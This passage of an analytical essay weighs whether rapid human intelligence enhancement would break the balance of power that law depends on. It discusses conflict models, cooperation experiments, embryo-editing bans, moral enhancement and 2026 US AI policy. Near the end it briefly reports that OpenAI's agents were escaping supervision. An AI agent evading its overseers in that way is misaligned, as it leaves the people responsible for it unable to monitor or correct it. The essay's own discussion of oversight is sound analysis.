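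Their prediction combines two causes of violence. Contempt would lead enhanced people to attack only if they also had something to gain, but fear could start a war that neither side wanted. Ordinary people couldn't be certain that enhanced people were harmless. If enhanced people noticed this suspicion, they would have a reason to arm themselves, which would look like proof of bad intentions.

Annas and colleagues also think human rights depend on everyone belonging to one species. But sharing a species is weak protection, since slave traders belonged to the same species as their victims. A 50-point gain in IQ wouldn't create a new species, because enhanced people could still have children with ordinary people. Even in Lee Silver's scenario of two classes, it takes 300 years for having children together to become difficult. The authors illustrate the split with Silver's forecast and Nancy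 Kress's novels, which show that people can imagine such a split but not that anyone can predict it.

### Would there be two separate groups?

Bostrom and Roache doubt that society would divide cleanly. If people can choose among many enhancements, some will have none, some a few and some many. These differences would add to existing ones in talent, schooling and experience. Someone whose IQ rose from 85 to 100 would still score lower than half of the unenhanced population.

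How much the two groups overlap depends on the size of the gain. Suppose that enhancement raises the average IQ of those who receive it and leaves the usual spread of 15 points. In a country with 60 million ordinary people, the bell curve gives these results:

| Average gain | Chance that a random ordinary person outscores a random enhanced one | Ordinary people above the enhanced average |
|---|---|---|
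| 5 points | 41% | 22 million |
| 30 points | 8% | 1.4 million |
| 50 points | 0.9% | 26,000 |
| 105 points | About 1 in 3 million | None |

A 50-point jump would therefore leave the continuum mostly intact. If 60,000 people took a drug with that effect, about 30,000 of them would end up above 150, joining 26,000 people already there. Universities and companies have long employed such people. A real gap would open only with something like Benson-Tilsen's target of 205, which no ordinary person would come near.

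A fast jump would also leave less time for a continuum to develop between enhanced and unenhanced people. Bostrom and Roache imagine a market with many products, but the first strong treatment might be the only one for years, so people would either have it or not. Governments and employers could sort people by whether they had it, even if the two groups' abilities overlapped, because a medical record is easier to check than a person's intelligence.

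Bostrom and Roache also reply that enhancement could make people more equal. They say biomedical enhancements tend to help the least able most, because correcting a specific deficit is easier than improving a brain that already works very well. Suppose a drug moves everyone with an IQ below 120 halfway to 120. Someone at 80 rises to 100 and someone at 110 rises to 115, so the gap between them shrinks from 30 points to 15.

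This is a good reason to expect mild drugs to be less divisive than people fear, but it doesn't apply to a method designed to exceed the human range. The least able may also be slow to benefit because, as Bostrom and Roache acknowledge, people with low intelligence may be less likely to seek enhancement unless a doctor suggests it. Drug regulators approve treatments for diseases, so healthy people who want a drug for enhancement may need to find a sympathetic doctor, which is easier for the well connected.

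### Groups that could fight but don't

Bostrom and Roache also point out that men and women, the healthy and the sick, and the educated and the uneducated could come into conflict but usually live in peace. Bostrom says the same of tall and short people. People in these groups share homes and families, and few would kill a relative to help strangers in their own group. The first enhanced people would start with similar ties, because enhanced children would have ordinary parents and enhanced adults would have ordinary friends and relatives.

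However, family ties do not always prevent mass killing. In Rwanda, Hutu and Tutsi spoke the same language and often married each other. Belgian colonial rulers favoured the Tutsi minority and issued identity cards that recorded each person's group. In 1994, during a civil war, Hutu extremists organised the murder of at least half a million Tutsi in about 100 days. Their propaganda had warned that the Tutsi planned to dominate the Hutu again.

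This is close to the first strike that Annas and colleagues fear, though the two groups did not differ in ability. The killers had an official label for their victims, a story about future domination and a government willing to organise the murders. A sudden jump in intelligence would provide the label and make the story more believable, but it wouldn't create a government willing to kill, so much would depend on whether the country was stable when the jump happened.

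### How a fair country could still divide

In *Liberalism and Human Genetic Enhancement* (2025), the philosopher Greg Bognar imagines a liberal democracy in which genetic enhancements are safe, affordable, voluntary and available to everyone. The country still divides because many of its people distrust the authorities.

Bognar's explanation is knowledge resistance, which means rejecting or avoiding good evidence. He compares it to people refusing Covid vaccines. The science of enhancement would be hard to follow, and people would have to trust regulators and large companies. Many also believe that natural things are safe, or that changing our genes would destroy our humanity. People with more education would be more likely to accept the treatments, although Bognar notes that plenty of educated people believe nonsense. Politicians could win votes by encouraging the distrust.

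Over time, families that accepted enhancement would become healthier, cleverer and richer, and would work mostly with others like themselves. The rest would find it harder to get good jobs and university places, even if everyone kept the same legal rights.

A liberal government would struggle to respond to a gap between enhanced people and those who refused treatment. It couldn't force people to accept treatment, and offering it free would change nothing because it was already available. Restricting enhancement would impose one group's moral beliefs on everyone else. Paying compensation would reward people for rejecting evidence. On one common theory of justice, inequality is unfair only when people are worse off through no choice of their own, so the government might not owe anything to those who refused.

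That last point doesn't apply well to their children, who didn't choose to be born without enhancement. Bognar mentions that parents would make many of these choices but gives this little weight. He also assumes that the treatments are safe, but someone might refuse a new genetic treatment out of caution, and might be right to.

The division Bognar describes would probably take generations, so a sudden jump wouldn't cause it. But it shows that society could divide even if enhancement were widely available. A very fast jump would make the problem worse in one respect, because people would have to decide about enhancement before anyone knew its long-term effects. Bognar adds that the enhanced could become the oppressed group if politicians used distrust of elites to win power.

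### Do intelligent groups cooperate more?

If enhanced people worked well together, they would be more useful partners and more dangerous opponents. Economists have tested whether intelligence is linked to cooperation by having people play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly.

In *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016) gave students a reasoning test, then had high and low scorers play a repeated game in separate groups, without telling them why. If both players in a pair cooperated, each earned 48 points. If only one cooperated, that player earned 12 and the other earned 50. If neither did, each earned 25. After every round, the pair had a 75 percent chance of playing another.

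High and low scorers cooperated about equally often at first. Cooperation then rose to between 80 and 90 percent among high scorers but stayed around 40 percent among low scorers. Much of the difference came from low scorers who betrayed a partner just after both had cooperated, giving up a good relationship for 2 extra points. High scorers were at least as quick as low scorers to punish a betrayal.

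Intelligence didn't always lead to cooperation, which was low in nearly all the groups when the chance of another round was only 50 percent. The incentives help explain why. At 75 percent, a pair plays four rounds on average. Steady cooperation earns a player 192 points, while betraying at once earns 125 if the partner never cooperates again. At 50 percent, the average is two rounds, and the advantage of cooperating shrinks to 21 points (96 against 75). Enhanced people might therefore be reliable partners while they expected to need ordinary people, but less reliable if they expected that need to end.

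Mixed groups are more relevant to a divided society. *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2022) compared mixed groups in Heidelberg with groups separated by intelligence score. Mixing raised cooperation overall. In roughly the first half of a session, lower scorers playing among themselves cooperated about 22 percentage points less often than players in mixed groups. Higher scorers playing among themselves cooperated about 10 points more often than players in mixed groups, but this difference later disappeared. Higher scorers were less forgiving in mixed groups, probably because their partners made more mistakes.

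The players in that experiment didn't know each other's scores, but people would often know who was enhanced. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found that revealing players' intelligence reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. The more intelligent players trusted their partners less when they knew their partners were less able. In another game, players had to coordinate but preferred different outcomes. There, the more intelligent players tried to force the outcome they preferred when the payoffs were fairly equal, but gave way when the payoffs were more unequal.

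These results come from students in the ordinary range, with scores from about 76 to 127 in Heidelberg, and the stakes were small. If the pattern continued at higher scores, enhanced people would cooperate easily with each other and be wary of everyone else. In the coalition model, they would then use nearly all of their combined strength, while ordinary people would waste much of theirs.

### Institutions fitted to present abilities

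In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) propose a general method for examining claims such as that raising intelligence would have bad consequences overall. They ask critics who believe this whether lowering intelligence would be good. Most people say no, which implies that society is at a peak, where a move in either direction makes things worse. Few points on a curve are peaks, so Bostrom and Ord think the critic should have to explain why we are at one.

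Without an explanation, they suspect status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. They cite a survey that asked Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. Some customers already had much more reliable service than others. About 60 percent of those with reliable service wanted to keep it, and only 6 percent wanted the cheaper, unreliable service. Of those with unreliable service, 58 percent wanted to keep it, and only 6 percent wanted the reliable service.

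In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen explains that we might be at a peak because institutions are in equilibrium with people's current abilities. A court system designed for ordinary witnesses would struggle if everyone suddenly became much cleverer or much less clever. He adds that institutions would be poor at using the new intelligence, so they would fall further behind.

This answers the reversal test, but only as an objection to speed. Suppose intelligence rises by 50 points in total and institutions close a tenth of the remaining gap each year. If the rise is spread evenly over 50 years, the gap levels off at about 9 points. If it happens all at once, the gap starts at 50 points and takes nine years to fall below 20. If law enforcement broke down whenever the gap exceeded 20 points, the slow rise would never cause a breakdown and the sudden one would cause a breakdown lasting nine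 years, even though intelligence would reach the same final level in both cases.

Bostrom and Ord consider a similar objection about the problems of the transition, such as schools needing new curricula and some parents having trouble raising children cleverer than they are. They argue that these problems would occur only once, while the benefits would last, and that smarter people might cure diseases or anticipate disasters. This argument is persuasive for a modest improvement that reaches everyone, but less so if the transition could include a war, since the survivors might not be able to rebuild what they had lost.

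Bostrom and Ord also describe a thought experiment called the double reversal test. A poison in the water supply causes mild brain damage, and everyone accepts a genetic treatment that raises intelligence just enough to make up for it. Years later, the poison starts to disappear, so people will gradually become more intelligent than they were originally. Hardly anyone would add more poison to prevent this. They conclude that if it is good to let intelligence rise in this way, enhancement would have been good without the poison too.

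In their story, though, everyone recovers slowly and together. If the poison instead wore off overnight for one person in a thousand, many people would want to slow the change, and not necessarily out of bias. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that their test gives a less definite answer for very large changes, because a wide range of levels is more likely to include an optimum.

### When striking first pays

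Even if institutions kept working, a fast shift in power could give ordinary people a reason to attack. The political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell have studied this problem between countries. A rising power can promise to treat a declining one well, but once it is stronger, it may do better by breaking the promise. If no court or other outside authority can enforce the promise, the declining side may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

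A simple example shows why speed matters. Suppose ordinary and enhanced people share a prize worth 1 in each period, such as control of taxes and laws. Both sides value something in the next period at 0.9 times what it is worth now, so having the whole prize forever is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 10. A war costs each side 1, and the winner keeps the whole prize forever. For ordinary people:

**value of war = chance of winning × 10 − 1**

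If they have a 70 percent chance of winning now, fighting is worth 6. To avoid a war, the most that enhanced people can offer immediately is the whole prize for this period, worth 1. From the next period on, they will give ordinary people only as much as those people could expect from fighting then. Accepting the offer is therefore worth:

**1 + 0.9 × next period's value of war**

Whether ordinary people should accept depends on how quickly their chances are falling:

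| Chance of winning next period | Value of accepting | Value of fighting now |
|---|---|---|
| 68% | 6.22 | 6 |
| 65.6% | 6.00 | 6 |
| 50% | 4.60 | 6 |
| 20% | 1.90 | 6 |

If ordinary people's chance of winning a war drops by 2 percentage points, they do better by accepting a concession from enhanced people than by fighting. But if it drops by 50 points, the largest possible concession is worth less than a third of what they can expect from fighting. The same fall, from 70 to 20 percent, could happen peacefully at 4 points per period. It would take 13 periods, and enhanced people could offer enough in each to prevent a war.

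The result depends on several assumptions:

- each side acts as a single player and can start a war;
- both sides know the chances and costs, and can see the shift coming;
- a war settles the matter permanently;
- enhanced people can't hand over more than one period's prize in advance;
- nobody can enforce a promise about the future;
- the shift will happen whatever deal the two sides make.

Changing some of these numbers and assumptions would make peace more likely. If enhanced people's inventions made the prize 3.3 times as large from the next period onwards, ordinary people would do better by accepting even if their chance of winning fell to 20 percent. They might also accept if they could slow the shift down, or if enhanced people gave up some of their strength. Raising ordinary people's losses from war would deter them less than one might expect, because it would also reduce what they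 could demand later. Those losses would have to be 6 instead of 1 before accepting became as good as fighting.

The assumption that each side acts as one player is the least realistic. Parents wouldn't join a war against their own enhanced children, and many employers would want to hire enhanced people. But a first strike wouldn't require everyone's agreement. A government could imprison enhanced people or seize their property while most citizens did nothing.

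The long warning from genetic methods would give institutions time to adapt, but the model implies that it would also give frightened people time to attack. Ordinary people would have the best chance of winning while the enhanced were still children. If the children gained influence gradually, the shift in any one year might be too small to justify a war, but a generation that entered powerful jobs all at once would be more alarming.

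If the enhancement were instead a secret drug for adults, the early period might be peaceful, because ordinary people can't strike first against a threat they don't know about. Once the secret came out, nobody would know how many people had taken the drug, and a suspicious government might persecute clever people who had never taken it.

### What would enhanced people want?

Power is dangerous mainly in the hands of people who want to misuse it. Millidge argues that enhanced humans would be harder to align than AI, meaning it would be harder to make sure their goals are compatible with everyone else's. Part of his argument is that human thoughts are private. Also, a company can retrain a model that behaves badly, but no decent government could do the same to a citizen.

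Enhanced people would probably still share human values. They would have grown up in families, and they would feel pain and usually care about their friends. Nobody knows how to guarantee that an AI system will care about anyone, so an enhanced person would have a better starting point than an AI system, though she would be harder to inspect or correct.

However, some human values would make matters worse. When Bostrom argues against treating human nature as sacred, he lists murder, torture, racism and genocide among the things it produces. The people who committed history's worst crimes also had human values, so sharing those values makes an enhanced person easier to understand but not necessarily kind.

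Greater intelligence might not make her wise either. Benson-Tilsen's definition of intelligence leaves out kindness, conscientiousness and emotional control. He imagines a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength. If the child also gained an adult's self-control, little harm would follow, but strength alone would be disastrous. He fears that enhancement aimed at IQ could similarly make people more capable without making them wiser.

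He also gives reasons why the first enhanced people might be unusual. People who use a controversial technology may be more reckless or overconfident than average, and parents who choose it may push their children towards their own causes. Someone who has always been the cleverest person in the room may stop listening to advice. These are guesses, and the opposite could be true if the parents most eager to use the technology were careful and planned far ahead.

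The number of enhanced people affects how much their individual characters matter. Suppose that one in a hundred would kill to gain power. A group of ten would have about a 10 percent chance of including such a person, while a group of 1,000 would almost certainly include several. The larger group would be far more dangerous if any one member could take over a country alone, but safer if none could, because about 990 of its members could help to stop the others. Copies of an AI model offer less of this protection, since a flaw in one is normally present in all.

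The protection would be weaker if enhanced people came to see everyone else as enemies. Benson-Tilsen thinks persecution could make them antisocial, nihilistic or reckless. Treating enhanced children as future tyrants would give them a reason to stick together and could help create the hostile group that Annas and colleagues predict. A better childhood might prevent this, but it would come too late for adults who took a drug. A finance director who already planned to steal from her pension fund, for example, would be better able to do it after treatment.

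## What could keep the balance, and would it work?

According to the argument, some minds will quickly become much smarter than the rest, this will give them large advantages, and law depends on nobody having such advantages. For the balance to break, some of the enhanced people must also want to break the rules. Keeping the balance means making at least one of these claims false. For example, a ban would try to stop anyone from becoming much smarter, while moral enhancement would try to change what smarter people want.

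### Banning changes to embryos

Annas and colleagues, who fear that ordinary and genetically altered humans would kill each other, drafted a treaty to prevent the alterations. Member countries would have to stop anyone from starting a pregnancy with an embryo, egg or sperm cell that had been deliberately given inheritable changes. They would also have to ban cloning and regulate fertility clinics, and no country could exempt itself from part of the treaty. Annas and colleagues want an international ban because scientists can move abroad to avoid a national one. They suggest that an oversight body could publicly denounce violators, but they leave the other details of enforcement for later.

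Many countries already have such a ban without the treaty. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, a 2020 survey of policies in 96 countries, found that 75 prohibited pregnancies with genetically modified embryos, five of them with exceptions. None of the other 21 explicitly allowed them. The closest thing to an international ban is the Oviedo Convention, a European treaty on human rights and medicine. It prohibits inheritable editing in the 29 countries that have ratified it, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Drawing a line* (2022).

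In the United States, the ban depends on about 100 words that Congress has added to its spending bills every year for roughly a decade (Undark, *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance*, 2026). Those words prevent the Food and Drug Administration from considering any clinical trial involving edited embryos. If Congress left them out one year, companies could start applying. One likely applicant is Origin Genomics, a New York start-up that wants to prove the benefits of editing disease-causing genes outweigh the risks (Stein, *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*, 2026).

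Much of the current opposition is about safety. In 2025, three gene and cell therapy organisations called for a global ten-year moratorium on inheritable editing because they considered it too risky (Flinn, 2025, *Gene Therapy Organizations Call for 10-Year Ban on Heritable Genome Editing*). Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, defend a delay of at least ten years, adding that there is little medical need and the ethical questions remain open.

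But editing is getting safer. Palmgren (2026), in *Base Editing Rewrites Embryo Genomes Precisely*, describes the first use in human embryos of a technique that changes single letters of DNA without cutting both strands. It avoided the large chromosome damage common with older methods, although some edits still land in the wrong place or in only some of an embryo's cells. A ban based on safety will lose support as the technology improves. The danger to the balance of power would also grow, because more parents would be willing to edit their embryos.

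Treaties can also fail over side issues. France and Germany proposed a United Nations treaty against human cloning, and hardly any government wanted cloned babies. But governments disagreed about whether to also ban cloning embryos for medical research. In November 2003, they voted 80 to 79 to suspend the talks, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations* (2003). The UN eventually settled for a non-binding declaration. A treaty on editing could stall in the same way if some countries wanted to allow editing for fatal diseases.

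Even a successful treaty would leave some countries outside. Gregory Stock, an advocate of genetic enhancement whom Annas and colleagues cite, thinks every country would have an economic reason to defect and capture the market. Undark reports that one start-up, Preventive, has considered experimenting in the United Arab Emirates. Another, Bootstrap Bio, which advertises the prospect of genes for intelligence, has considered testing gene editing on adults in a lightly regulated zone in Honduras. If each of the 21 countries without a ban in the 2020 survey had a 2 percent chance every year of inviting such a company, the chance that none would do so within five years would be about 12 percent.

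One foreign clinic would not upset the balance of power, though. Even a ban that some people evaded might keep the number of enhanced children in the hundreds instead of the millions. But those children would come disproportionately from families and governments that ignore rules. *HIA and X-risk part 2* argues that governments that defied international pressure over enhancement would probably defy rules on AI too.

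Punishing the people who break a ban is also difficult. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who created the first gene-edited babies, spent three years in prison and was fined about $430,000, according to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses*. Embryo screening can already cost $50,000 (Michigan Public, 2026), and a clinic charging that much could cover the fine with nine customers. Prison is a stronger deterrent for doctors, but it would make no sense to imprison the enhanced children. Veit (2018), in *Cognitive Enhancement and the Threat of Inequality*, asks whether courts would order people to have brain surgery or to change their DNA back.

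A ban's wording matters too. British legislators thought a 1990 law had banned human cloning, but it defined an embryo in terms of fertilisation, which cloning doesn't involve. In November 2001, a court ruled that the law therefore did not cover cloned embryos. Parliament closed the gap two weeks later, with a penalty of up to ten years in prison. A higher court later decided that the original law had covered cloned embryos. Congress, by contrast, took five years to close the gap that Compaq had used to avoid tax. But Parliament could act before anyone had produced a cloned baby, whereas an enhanced lawyer might keep quiet about a gap until her clients had used it.

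A larger gap is that the proposed treaty covers only inheritable changes, so it would not apply to drugs, brain implants, gene editing in adults or AI. Choosing among unaltered embryos would also remain legal. The treaty would therefore ban a slow route to higher intelligence but none of the routes that could greatly raise an adult's intelligence within months.

### Giving everyone access

Benson-Tilsen would rather make enhancement available to everyone. He thinks people who invented a powerful method would have a strong moral duty to share it, though not necessarily at once. Keeping it for a chosen group would cause justified anger, and in many cases he doubts anyone could control who got it. Because parents also use embryo screening to avoid disease, society has another reason to want equal access once the expensive early development is over.

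Veit goes further and argues that society can embrace cognitive enhancement "wholeheartedly". He sees no evidence that it would increase inequality, and he thinks the benefits could outweigh the harm if it did, since a single enhanced scientist might cure a disease. He argues that a ban would create a black market, where higher prices could make access more unequal than in a free market. He prefers subsidies for poor families, and suggests that banks might lend for enhancement as they do for education.

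However, Veit defends only changes that improve a person's chances of a good life. His examples include memory, self-discipline, patience and honesty, but he leaves out general intelligence because too much of it might make someone's life worse. His case for embracing enhancement therefore barely applies to a 50-point rise in IQ. He also defines enhancement by its effect on the life of the person enhanced, so a treatment that helped the finance director steal $40 million and enjoy it might qualify, even though it would harm her pensioners.

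Loans would work better for enhancing adults than for enhancing embryos. If a drug raised an adult's salary, she could start repaying the bank within months. If parents borrowed $50,000 at 6 percent to enhance an embryo and repaid nothing until the child turned twenty, they would owe about $160,000, and the child's salary would help repay it only if the child chose to contribute. Editing might eventually be much cheaper than today's most expensive screening, since Preventive's co-founder has estimated that it could cost as little as a few thousand dollars.

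In 2002, Annas and colleagues called equal access "pie in the sky". Fewer than 10 percent of the world's people had access to modern medical care, they wrote, and they thought it unreasonable even to discuss equal access to genetic enhancement until everyone did. This objection is strongest for treatments that need a fertility clinic. A pill would be easier to distribute, but its first users would still have a head start. If 10,000 people took it in the first year and the total doubled every year, it would take more than 12 years to reach 60 million, which is long enough for an enhanced junior accountant to become a finance director.

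Embryo enhancement would leave out everyone already born, even if all parents had access to it. Suppose every baby from 2040 onwards received a strong enhancement, and people worked from 20 to 65. Enhanced people would not make up half the workforce until the early 2080s, and no 60-year-old judge would be enhanced until 2100. Equal access would prevent a gap between rich and poor children, but there would still be a gap between those children and older people, including the police.

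Wide access also does not slow the change. In *Brain Wave*, everyone becomes smarter together, and the shops still close because too many people have quit dull jobs.

### Enhancing chosen people slowly

Yudkowsky and Soares want enhanced researchers to work out how to make a superintelligence safe. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, they argue that people one or two steps beyond Einstein might learn to notice when they were fooling themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares also want governments to halt the most advanced AI research first, because the safety work might take decades.

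Yudkowsky and Soares admit that it is "entirely reasonable" to worry that the group would try to seize power. People who act on behalf of others often pursue their own interests, as when a finance director steals from the fund she works for. Yudkowsky and Soares think these problems are manageable, provided that the people are visibly altruistic from the start, their intelligence rises slowly, and they work in a well-designed institution that gives them good incentives.

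Choosing altruistic people is hard because ambitious people can pretend to be altruistic. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants secretly want power and the rest are altruists. If the selectors judge 80 percent of each group correctly, they will accept 720 altruists and 20 impostors. A team of twenty chosen at random from those accepted would have a 43 percent chance of including at least one impostor. Years of personal sacrifice for others would be better evidence than an interview, but an embryo has no such record. Selecting for altruism would therefore work only with adult treatments, and no known adult treatment produces a large gain in intelligence.

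Raising intelligence slowly would give other people time to react. If each researcher gained 5 IQ points a year, supervisors could stop the treatment when someone began to behave badly. But a patient schemer would know this and behave well until the last dose. The institution could limit the damage by letting nobody act alone and having outsiders check the accounts. Ordinary supervisors would still be trying to control people much smarter than themselves, which is a small version of the problem the institution was meant to avoid.

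Selection also conflicts with open access, because somebody has to decide who qualifies. Benson-Tilsen considers restricted access impractical and ethically fraught, and warns that if one country enhanced its own people and refused to share the method, its rivals might rush to build advanced AI to avoid falling behind.

### Making people more moral

Doctors might be able to create altruists instead of looking for them. In 2008, the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that humanity's power to do harm was outgrowing its morality, and that researchers should develop biological treatments to improve moral character. In *Too Clever for Our Own Good?*, Gibson (2022) summarises their reasoning. Advances in fields such as genetics may let a small group cause a global catastrophe, so even a tiny chance that someone will try is too high. The people who most need moral enhancement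 are also the least likely to volunteer for it, so Persson and Savulescu concluded that a safe, effective treatment should be compulsory, like education.

The philosopher John Harris objects that a fully effective treatment would have to make people unable to do wrong. They would lose their freedom, and their good deeds would no longer be virtuous, because they could not have acted otherwise. Vojin Rakić adds that compulsory treatment would take away people's ability to be moral together, which he considers essential to humanity.

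A milder treatment might avoid Harris's objection. A kind upbringing makes people less likely to steal without depriving them of the choice, and a drug that increased sympathy could work in the same way. But it would sometimes fail. If 10,000 of a million enhanced people would otherwise commit a serious crime, and the treatment dissuaded 99 percent of them, 100 offenders would remain. Police could probably cope with 100 embezzlers, but not with 100 people who could each start a deadly pandemic. Mild moral enhancement would therefore do more to reduce crimes like embezzlement than to prevent the catastrophes that worried Persson and Savulescu.

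Gibson thinks the treatment might not need to be compulsory, because people learn how to behave from those around them. If most people took it willingly, the rest might become more moral too. This could help with ordinary temptations, but someone already planning a fraud might instead take advantage of her colleagues' increased trust. Gibson also considers it practically impossible to get every country to agree to a compulsory programme. A clinic could avoid part of this problem by refusing to raise anyone's intelligence without moral treatment, as long as its customers couldn't get the enhancement elsewhere.

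Nobody has developed a safe moral enhancement of the kind Persson and Savulescu describe, and it would be hard to measure whether one worked. A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* points out that wisdom has no "WQ" test comparable to an IQ test. A questionnaire about honesty would be a poor substitute, because a dishonest person could give the right answers. A government running a compulsory programme might also be tempted to count obedience as morality.

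### Giving enforcers the same tools

The proposals so far would change who becomes smarter or what those people want. Governments could instead try to match enhanced people's abilities. AI makes this possible without waiting for a generation of enhanced detectives, and the United States took several steps toward this in 2026.

A June executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to the most advanced AI models up to 30 days before their release. The order says it creates no licensing requirement. But on June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result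 as a licensing system in practice.

Early access helps officials prepare for what criminals will soon be able to buy. In 30 days, they could test a model on government networks and fix some of the weaknesses it found. Early access does much less to close the gap between the government and the model's developer. If a company's staff use a model for six months before its release, they still have at least a five-month lead over the government. Local police also get nothing from the framework unless federal officials share what they learn.

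The withdrawal in June shows how quickly a government can act against a commercial AI model. But taking a model off sale doesn't delete it from the developer's computers, and it deprives honest customers of the model, including companies that use it to defend their networks. Withdrawal would not work against open-weight models, which are some months behind commercial ones, because nobody can recall them.

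On September 29, AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the auditors may start work before they know what standards to apply.

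Auditors would make it harder for a company to hide its problems. For example, they might have noticed earlier that OpenAI's agents were escaping supervision. But the pension fund's finance director has already worked out which transfers its auditors sample. An AI company's auditors will need access to its internal records, the freedom to choose what they check, and perhaps models as capable as the ones they are checking. They won't look for customers who use AI to commit fraud unless that is part of their job.

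A government could also gain too much power. Officials with early access to every leading model would have an advantage over courts, journalists and opposition parties. The public can't easily tell whether officials use that access to look for dangers or to pursue their own aims. The administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

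How much equal tools would help also depends on where the finance director's advantage comes from. If it comes from exclusive use of an AI model, giving the police the same model removes it. If it comes from her own brain, she may keep her advantage, because she can use the model too. In the coalition model, it takes 10,000 people, each using a tenth of their strength, to contain a mind as strong as 1,000 people. If AI makes each person five times as effective, 2,000 are enough. But if it also makes the mind five times as effective, it takes 10,000 again.

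None of these proposals makes the law less dependent on people being roughly equal in power. Random audits do so in a small way, since intelligence doesn't help anyone predict them. The table shows which claim each proposal tries to make false:

| Proposal | Claim it attacks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on altering embryos | Some minds become much smarter | Some countries opt out, and the faster routes stay legal |
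| Wide access | They become smarter than everyone else | First users keep a lead for years |
| Slow enhancement of chosen people | The rise is quick, and some of the enhanced want to misuse it | Impostors can pass the selection |
| Moral enhancement | Some of the enhanced want to break the rules | No suitable treatment exists |
| Early government access to AI | Smarter minds have large advantages over enforcers | Developers stay ahead, and enhanced people can use AI too |
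| Auditors and safety teams | Order weakens before it can adapt | The commitments are voluntary and cover only AI companies |
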